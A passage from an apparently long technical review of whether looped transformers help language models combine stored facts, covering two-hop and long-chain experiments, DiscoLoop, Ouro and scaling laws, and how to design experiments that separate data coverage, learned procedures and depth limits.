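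*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped and non-looped pretrained language models of equal depth. According to the summary in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), the looped models were worse at predicting ordinary text and answering questions about memorized facts, but came close to or beat the non-looped models on reasoning benchmarks. The weaker memory is unsurprising because the looped models have fewer weights. The reasoning result is more informative, although general benchmarks can't show whether the models were combining facts in new ways.

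### Facts never used in a combination

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) applied both controls to two-hop questions. Its data followed Wang and colleagues' design, which keeps 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training examples.

A four-layer transformer that ran its layers once scored zero on questions that combined the set-aside facts, and so did an unlooped eight-layer transformer, however long it trained. When the four layers ran twice, the model learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 epochs (complete passes through the training data). When they ran four times, it needed only about 2,000 epochs and less time overall.

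The eight-layer model ran as many serial steps as the four-layer model looped twice, and it had twice as many layer weights. Too few serial steps therefore can't explain why it failed while the looped model succeeded.

Kohli and colleagues looked for the bridge entity and the answer in the models' internal states. In the eight-layer model, the bridge entity was detectable by about layer 5 when the facts had appeared in two-hop examples. With set-aside facts, it became detectable only around layer 7, and the answer never did. That left almost no layers for the second lookup. But larger versions of Wang and colleagues' model also failed on set-aside facts, which suggests that the main problem was the missing copy rather than too little depth.

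The looped model learned in stages. It first memorized its training examples, then learned to answer new questions about ordinary facts. Its accuracy on set-aside facts rose only after its accuracy on those new questions was nearly perfect. Shared weights made a general solution available, but the model needed further training to learn it.

### Chains longer than any in training

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether looped models could follow longer chains than they had trained on. Training started with single facts and two-hop questions. The researchers added the next length only when the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length.

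In an earlier version of this experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. But altering a model's internal states on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. If several people can have the same teacher, chains that start from different people tend to merge, so a model can guess the end without following the whole chain. The researchers prevented this by making every relation a permutation, so no two people share a teacher.

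On the new data, a four-layer model run once learned only two or three hops. Six passes through the same layers were enough for 13 hops, and eight passes were enough for 16. Unlooped models with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned longer chains than the four-layer model run once, but shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth. So the number of steps limited the length of the chain, as the limit account predicts, but the unlooped models learned shorter chains than their depth allowed.

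None of the unlooped models could answer questions with more hops than those they had learned. Looped models could if they ran more passes than in training, but only if they had been trained with more than four. With extra passes, the model trained with six passes reached 17 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 24.

These two models had also trained on chains of different lengths. When Kohli and colleagues trained all the models on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-pass model reached 14 hops with extra passes and the eight-pass model reached 19. Another model, trained with a random number of passes between two and eight, also reached 19.

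The speed of learning suggests that the models were reusing a procedure. In the main experiment, the model with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but fewer than about 8,000 for each further hop. The algorithm account would predict this pattern for a model that has learned to look up one link and can repeat the lookup. This result required a change of architecture, though. In tests, larger blocks didn't consistently improve the ratio of the longest chain answered to the longest chain learned.

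Too many passes make the answers worse, a problem called overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The margin grew over the first passes and then declined. Its peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make those answers wrong. For the model trained with a varying number of passes, using more than 15 did not further improve results on long chains.

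A stopping rule can reduce the damage. Kohli and colleagues ended the loop once the model's prediction had nearly stopped changing and the model was fairly confident. Stability alone was a poor signal because a prediction could stay almost the same from one pass to the next while the model was still uncertain.

The results also depended on the starting weights. The main experiments used an initialisation in which the block at first leaves its input unchanged. Of five runs of a five-pass model with standard random weights, one benefited from extra passes without declining later, one was stable but gained nothing, and three improved to varying degrees and then got worse.

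### Why finding the bridge entity isn't always enough

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave looped models a harder test. Its data contained two separate groups of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts about each group and the same 50 relations in both. Training included every individual fact, but two-hop examples came only from the first group. In Kohli and colleagues' data, by contrast, the entities in set-aside facts appeared in two-hop examples through other facts.

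A looped transformer with two passes correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group, but only 8.3% of those about the second. An unlooped model of equal depth scored below 20% on the first group and almost zero on the second.

The looped model had stored the facts, since it could recall each one in a single pass. It had also found the bridge entity. After the first pass of a two-hop question, the researchers could decode the bridge with a probability of almost 1 in both groups. The second pass therefore started with the right person and had access to the right fact, yet the model usually gave the wrong answer about the second group.

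The problem was how the first pass represented the bridge entity. When someone asks directly about Petra Solm, the block receives the embedding of her name. In a two-hop question, the second pass instead receives the first pass's output. That output can differ greatly from her embedding and still decode to her name, as long as her name scores higher than every other name.

Fu and colleagues measured this difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the bridge entity's state and its embedding was only 0.33 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. Entities in the second group had never served as bridges in training, so training had not pushed the model to represent them in a form the next pass could use.

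To test this explanation, the researchers changed the state between the two passes, at the one position where the bridge entity appears:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most probable token

Without any change to the weights, setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the second group from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 accuracy approached 100% on both groups. This is strong evidence about the cause, because the trained weights already contained everything the model needed to answer. It also supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that the first lookup's output may not suit the second lookup.

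Fu and colleagues built this correction into a new architecture, also called DiscoLoop. After each pass except the last, the model calculates a probability for every token at each position. It averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and adds the average to the state. These models reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups. In a three-hop version of the task, DiscoLoop scored about 65% on the second group, while the ordinary looped model stayed near zero.

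The ordinary looped model might have done better with different training. Fu and colleagues provided two two-hop examples for each fact about the first group, while Kohli and colleagues' data had about seven per fact. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts greatly sped up learning. The remedy may also be harder to apply to ordinary names, because a name that takes several tokens has no single embedding to add.

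Evidence that DiscoLoop helps with ordinary text is limited. Among 440-million-parameter models pretrained on 20 billion tokens, it averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. None of those benchmarks isolates two-hop questions about set-aside facts.

### Storing knowledge and using it

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested looping at a much larger scale. They trained two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, the two models matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The ordinary models included some from other developers, trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

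The same researchers ran better-controlled experiments on small models. In the first, models with 1 million to 40 million parameters memorized invented biographies, using either one pass through their layers or four. Both the looped and unlooped models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase their capacity for individual facts. Looping could still save space on two-hop questions if, as Johnston and colleagues' results suggest, an ordinary model has to store each fact twice.

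The second experiment tested how well models use what they have stored. Each problem combined many additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, and the model had to give the result without writing intermediate steps. Accuracy on the longest problems in each training set was:

| Layers stored × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
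| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Every looped model beat the unlooped model with the same number of stored layers. All the looped models ran 12 layers in total, so the unlooped 12-layer model is the more informative comparison. Three layers run four times did far better than that model on 24 operations, with a quarter of the layer weights. Six layers run twice didn't show this advantage and did slightly worse than the 12-layer model on 16 operations.

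Since the 12-layer model ran just as many steps, its failure on long problems can't be due to depth alone. All the models had the same training budget, so it might have caught up if trained longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that shared weights leave fewer possible solutions for training to search through, which would make a repeated procedure easier to learn.

Looping had a similar benefit on three-hop questions like those in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Models with more passes needed fewer training questions to learn to answer every held-out question, but they weren't tested on facts that had never appeared in a combination during training.

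Zhu and colleagues also prove that looping can, in principle, combine stored facts as quickly as pointer doubling combines facts in the prompt. The number of passes their one-layer looped model needs grows only with the logarithm of the path's length, but the model's width has to be twice the number of entities. For a million people, each token would need a list of two million numbers, so the theorem has little bearing on models of practical width.

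### How much is another pass worth?

Ouro was trained to use up to four passes, and it gained little or nothing from running more. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter base model scored 41.2% after one pass, 67.5% after four and 64.5% after eight. The larger reasoning model fell much further on the mathematics and science problems of OlympiadBench, from 76.4% after four passes to 39.3% after eight. Because Ouro was trained to use several passes, its one-pass scores are a poor guide to how well an ordinary model would do.

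Schwethelm and colleagues conclude from Ouro and another looped model, Parcae, that useful depth stays close to the depth used in training. In Parcae, the benefit of extra passes levelled off at about the average number used in training. Kohli and colleagues' models generalized further beyond their training, perhaps because every extra hop required the same operation. Most benchmark questions don't have this regular structure.

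Schwethelm and colleagues' own experiments measured how much a repeated block contributes to text prediction. Every model ran 20 layers. The looped ones had two separate layers at each end and a shared block of eight, four or two layers, which ran two, four or eight times. The researchers then fitted a formula to 116 training runs in which the model's effective size is

N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, repeating the block would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes did about as much as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks.

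On this estimate, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. Adding a second channel to carry information between passes raised φ to 0.65, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that this transfer can be a weak point.

Predicting text depends partly on how much a model has memorized, so a looped model could be worse at predicting text without being worse at combining facts. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, beyond random variation, on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, and they leave open how looping affects reasoning.

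Looped models matched in depth in this way have fewer parameters than unlooped models, while those matched in parameters use more computation. Mixture-of-experts models make it possible to match both parameters and computation. Each of their layers contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Adding experts therefore adds parameters with little effect on the computation per token.

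*SMELT* (2026) describes such a comparison, which also matched the memory each model needed while generating text. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and reached the same loss as the ordinary ones with 6.8–18.0% less training computation. The largest had 54 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. But the looped models were also narrower and ran 50% more layers than the ordinary ones, so some of their advantage could come from trading width for depth, which can help ordinary transformers too.

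Further passes bring diminishing returns even with many experts. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a study from Meta published in September, compared formulas for the benefit of looping. For models without experts, the best one treats R passes as adding

κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

parameters, where N_loop is the size of the looped block, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. The benefit approaches a ceiling of κ₁ × N_loop however many passes the model runs. Fitted to models with up to eight passes, this formula predicted the loss at 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula like Schwethelm and colleagues', which has no ceiling.

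More experts raised the ceiling, probably because the router could send a token to different experts on different passes. Chen and colleagues report that, in a larger test, a looped model matched an ordinary mixture-of-experts model about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks with the same training computation. The looped model needed more computation to generate each token than its size would suggest.

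### What looping implies about fixed depth

Looping reduces the two-hop gap on set-aside facts, but a shortage of layers isn't the gap's main cause. Equally deep models without looping failed in experiments by Kohli and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues. Venuto and Venuto closed the same gap in an ordinary eight-layer transformer by changing only the training data. The limit account is therefore more convincing as a claim about where models store facts and the form in which they pass on intermediate results than about the number of steps.

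Saunshi and colleagues' work also suggests that models can get some of the benefit of looping without a loop. Kohli and colleagues report that Saunshi's team added a training penalty that pushed the weights of certain layers closer together, which improved the balance between reasoning and recall.

Depth is a better explanation for failures on long chains. Kohli and colleagues' models learned longer chains when trained with more passes, and some handled still longer chains with extra passes at test time. But an ordinary model of equal depth learned shorter chains than the looped ones, so a failure on a long chain doesn't show that the model has too few layers.

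Looping doesn't help a model store more individual facts. There is also little reason to expect it to fix the reversal curse, because running the same layers again doesn't supply the missing training signal for recalling A from B. None of these experiments tested reversed facts, or new sentence structures like those in COGS, where adding layers to ordinary transformers didn't help.

It is also unclear whether large looped models use their passes to combine facts. Kohli and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the internal states of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have tested whether a looped model of that size can combine facts that its training data never combined.

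## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

All three accounts can explain why a gap shrinks when a developer releases a larger model trained on more text. Their predictions differ when an experiment changes only one thing. In the table below, "coverage" includes the order in which the text states a fact and whether the fact appears as a first or second hop. "More parameters" means a wider model, because extra layers would also add serial steps.

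| Change | Coverage account | Algorithm account | Limit account |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same coverage | Little change once the models fit their training data | Gap narrows | Gap stays or widens |
| More coverage, same parameters | Gap narrows for items the new data covers | Gap also narrows for items it doesn't cover | Gap narrows only if the new data stores a fact in the missing direction or layer |
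| Another objective, same text | Little change | No firm prediction | Gap narrows if the objective trains the missing direction or layer |
| More serial steps, same parameters | Little change | Gap narrows if the model can repeat a procedure it has learned | Gap narrows on tasks with many steps |
| Facts in the prompt, not the weights | Depends on how familiar the combination is | Little difference | Gap narrows, except on very long chains |
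| Recognizing the answer, not recalling it | Gap narrows if the options make the question familiar | Little difference | Gap narrows for reversed facts but not for chains |

### What would count against each account

If a wider model solves items that its training data doesn't cover, and a narrower model trained on the same data fails, neither the coverage account nor the limit account can easily explain the difference. If width makes no difference over a large range, and even the narrowest models fitted their training data, the algorithm account loses support. Redhardt and colleagues found that size helped when training tasks covered the modules well, whereas the data exponent in Chang and colleagues' two-hop task hardly changed with model size.

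Another check is to compare models with equal loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data is fixed. If that held for generalization gaps, width and depth would matter only by lowering the loss. But Petty and colleagues' deeper models did better on COGS at equal perplexity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) also found that better perplexity doesn't always bring better performance on other tasks.

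A test of coverage should keep the number of examples fixed and change only their variety, as Uselis and colleagues did with images. Success on items that no chain of substitutions can reach would count against the coverage account. The limit account would be weakened if broader text closed a gap without supplying the missing direction or upper-layer copy of a fact.

Changing only the objective is a strong test because the text, and therefore its coverage, stays the same. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models on two-hop sentences of the form "Lantry 's teacher 's home town is Quillmouth". They trained some models to predict only the answer and others to predict every token, as ordinary language models do. The test questions were about entities that had never appeared in a two-hop example.

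One of their looped designs passes its first-pass prediction to the second pass as a token embedding. Its average peak accuracy was 100% when it trained on answers alone and 0% when it trained on every token. At the point where the model should identify Petra Solm, ordinary training pushes it to predict the next words, "home town". When the researchers dropped that one target from each two-hop sentence, peak accuracy rose to 81–98%, but accuracy later fell to 13% or less.

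The coverage account can't explain this difference, because the models were trained on identical text. But the objective mattered only in some architectures. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop never exceeded 1.2% under either objective. DiscoLoop had solved similar questions in Fu and colleagues' own format, so failure in one format is weak evidence of an architectural limit.

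*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also attributes two-hop failures to training. It concludes that fine-tuning usually stores a fact as an answer to produce, while the second hop requires the fact to be stored as an entity to read. The model combined facts stored as entities more often than facts it already knew, which a fixed architectural limit would have prevented.

Looping can test whether too few serial steps cause a gap, but the test needs an unlooped model of equal depth as a control, which Kohli and colleagues included. Filler tokens, which Brauer and colleagues tested, are another control. If filler alone closes a gap, too few serial steps can't have been the cause.

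Experiments that move facts from the weights to the prompt often change something else too. Detkov and colleagues used invented names when the facts were in the prompt and real names when the models had to rely on memory. They also tested prompts containing facts with real names, so that models could use both the prompt and memory. Accuracy on six-hop questions was then 36–71%, compared with 4–29% with invented names and 2–6% from memory alone. A cleaner comparison would teach a model invented facts through training and give it the same facts in the prompt, as Balesni and colleagues did.

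Recognition questions distinguish two versions of the limit account. With answer options, a model can look up a reversed fact in its usual direction, but it still needs both lookups to say whether Ivo Lantry's teacher comes from Quillmouth. Detkov and colleagues gave models graphs in the prompt and asked whether one node was exactly a certain number of steps from another. Although these questions supplied a candidate answer, accuracy fell from 93–100% at one step to 49–56% at three, where guessing gives about 50%.

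### Which experiments already exist

The next table shows where controlled or partly controlled experiments already exist. "Empty" means that no such experiment seems to have been published.

| Change | Reversed facts | Two-hop questions from memory | New sentence structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Berglund and colleagues: no gain | Karmim and colleagues: no gain for unexposed people | Kim and Linzen: no gain in small models |
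| More coverage | Golovneva and colleagues: large gain | Karmim and colleagues: large gain for exposed people | Moisio and colleagues: large gain |
| Another objective | Coda-Forno and colleagues: partial or complete gain | Zhang and Chen: depends on the architecture | Empty |
| More serial steps | Empty | Kohli and colleagues: gap closes | Petty and colleagues: no gain |
| Facts in the prompt | Berglund and colleagues: reversal becomes easy | Detkov and colleagues: accuracy rises to 100% | No direct equivalent |
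| Recognition | Calderon and colleagues: gap disappears | Empty | Empty |

One of the more useful experiments still to be run is training a looped model on facts stated in only one direction. Any gain from extra passes would count against one-directional storage as the explanation.

### Patterns in the errors

Some evidence is available without training new models. If coverage explains a gap, models should make fewer errors on combinations that are more common in the training data, or whose supporting contexts are more common. Chang and colleagues found this pattern in their two-hop task. A model with a general procedure should instead do about equally well on rare and common combinations, as long as it has learned the individual facts.

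Raw frequency can mislead because models also recall common facts better. Researchers should test only facts that the model can recall on their own, and count separately how often each fact appears as a second hop. Even then, the results wouldn't distinguish coverage from depth-local storage, since frequent use as a second hop could also cause the upper layers to store a copy of the fact.

If a model can't perform enough serial steps, its accuracy should instead drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps, however common the combination is. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The drop may be less sharp in practice, since some of Sanford and colleagues' models had some success with fewer layers than their theory requires for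 a full solution.

Kimi's results on chains in the prompt are between a steady decline and a sudden drop. If each added hop failed independently at the same rate, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time. In Detkov and colleagues' test, Kimi instead kept 82% of its previous accuracy at the fourth hop, 72% at the fifth and 50% at the sixth.

Such a decline doesn't prove that the model ran out of steps, because longer chains are also rarer in training. Yao and colleagues' small models needed both more data and more layers to handle longer chains. To separate the causes, researchers would have to check whether the point of failure moves when they add layers or when they add examples.

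### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run a factorial experiment, training models with every combination of low or high coverage and small or large width while keeping everything else fixed. The table shows three possible outcomes, giving the generalization gap in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Low coverage, small | High coverage, small | Low coverage, large | High coverage, large | Interaction |
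|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 60 | 31 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| Both needed | 60 | 55 | 58 | 5 | −48 |
| Either is enough | 60 | 7 | 10 | 5 | +48 |

The main effect of coverage is its average effect across the two sizes. When both factors are needed, high coverage changes the gap by 55 − 60 = −5 points in small models and by 5 − 58 = −53 in large ones, so the main effect is −29. The main effect of size is the average of −2 and −50, or −26. The interaction is the difference between coverage's effects in large and small models:

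(−53) − (−5) = −48

The main effects are −29 and −26 in all three outcomes, so we can't use them to tell the outcomes apart. Comparing an old model with a newer one that has both more parameters and broader data doesn't help either, because the gap falls from 60 to 5 in every outcome. The outcomes differ only in the middle columns.

If both factors are needed, experiments that change only one can be badly misleading. Widening the model at low coverage would shrink the gap by two points, and a team might conclude that an architectural limit was responsible. Another team might dismiss coverage after broadening the data for a small model and seeing a five-point improvement. Redhardt and colleagues' results resemble the case where both factors are needed, in which it makes little sense to credit either one with the whole improvement. A strict architectural limit, by contrast, would leave the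 gap near 60 in all four conditions.

Zhao and colleagues' results are closer to the case where either factor is enough. They replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some of the 500-million-parameter models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around or above the guessing rate. The smaller models became equally consistent once the share exceeded 20%. However, the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger models trained for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two, and it mostly measures whether a model learned the answer format.

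### How scoring can create an interaction

A scoring rule that gives no partial credit can make separate effects look as if they depend on each other. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently, and only a perfect answer counts. In this invented example, broader data and greater width each raise accuracy per token by 14 points:

| Condition | Accuracy per token | Perfect answers |
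|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 70% | 3% |
| Either change alone | 84% | 17% |
| Both changes | 98% | 82% |

The two effects add up when answers are scored per token, but the share of perfect answers makes it look as if the model needs both. A smooth improvement with size could look like a sudden jump for the same reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score where possible and looking for internal progress before the visible jump. For a generalization gap, researchers could report the probability of each correct token alongside exact accuracy.

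The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many apparent jumps disappear under continuous measures, but argues that some remain, including in modular arithmetic and translation. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise says that better metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it, and cites a study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

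### Chance variation between training runs

Random seeds can also produce jumps. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. On a related counting task, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others a sudden jump.

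The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token, so the scoring rule had not created them. One-layer models failed on longer numbers at every width tested, despite perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, so there was also a real capacity threshold. However, some runs first succeeded at smaller sizes than the one where the most common result jumped, so a researcher with one run per size could have put the threshold too high.

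Averages can be equally misleading. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A researcher who trained only one six-layer model could conclude, depending on the seed, that extra depth had closed the gap or made it much worse.

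To see how often this could mislead, suppose a small model succeeds in 30% of runs and a large one in 60% (again, invented numbers). With one run of each, the chance that only the large model succeeds is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, and that result would look like a breakthrough. The chance that only the small one succeeds is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. In the remaining 46% of cases, size seems to make no difference.

Claims about limits need many runs too. If a model fails in all n runs, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

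1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 53% for four runs and 1.5% for 200. So four failures are weak evidence that a model can't learn a task, unless a proof or a mechanism supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Chen used four or six seeds for each setting. In one of their designs, which was trained on every token, peak accuracy was about 50% in two seeds and 89–98% in the other four.

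### What outsiders can test on closed models

People who can only query a model can change the number of hops, add filler tokens, put invented facts in the prompt or replace open questions with multiple choice. They can sometimes control coverage too, as Balesni and colleagues did by fine-tuning GPT-4o on invented facts, which it could not have seen in pretraining. Such experiments show what a model can do with newly learned facts, but not why it succeeds with facts it already knew.

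For existing facts, outsiders have to substitute public text for the real training data, as Yang and colleagues did when they filtered the SOCRATES questions. The filtering makes shortcuts less likely, but a closed model's developer may have trained on documents that aren't public.

Another approach is to compare two copies of the same model. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose original training data is undisclosed, by training one copy with reworded test items and the other without them. Both copies had the same earlier training, so it could not explain the difference between them. This design measures the effect of adding coverage, but not how much coverage the original model had.

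Outsiders can't widen a closed model while keeping its data fixed, retrain it from other seeds, or count how often a fact appeared as a second hop. Models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen, let researchers alter internal states and simulate new seeds by replacing a few layers, as Zhao and colleagues did. Counting such combinations requires the training data, which is available for the Olmo models.

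It is difficult to show that something is absent from training data, even when the data is open. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, using an automated judge. In their manual check, the judge missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs in which the training item only partly matched the test problem. A stricter experiment would remove every combined statement about selected people from an Olmo corpus, train models of several widths from scratch with many seeds, and compare the results for those people with results for others who are equally well known. Nobody seems to have done this, probably because each run would be expensive.
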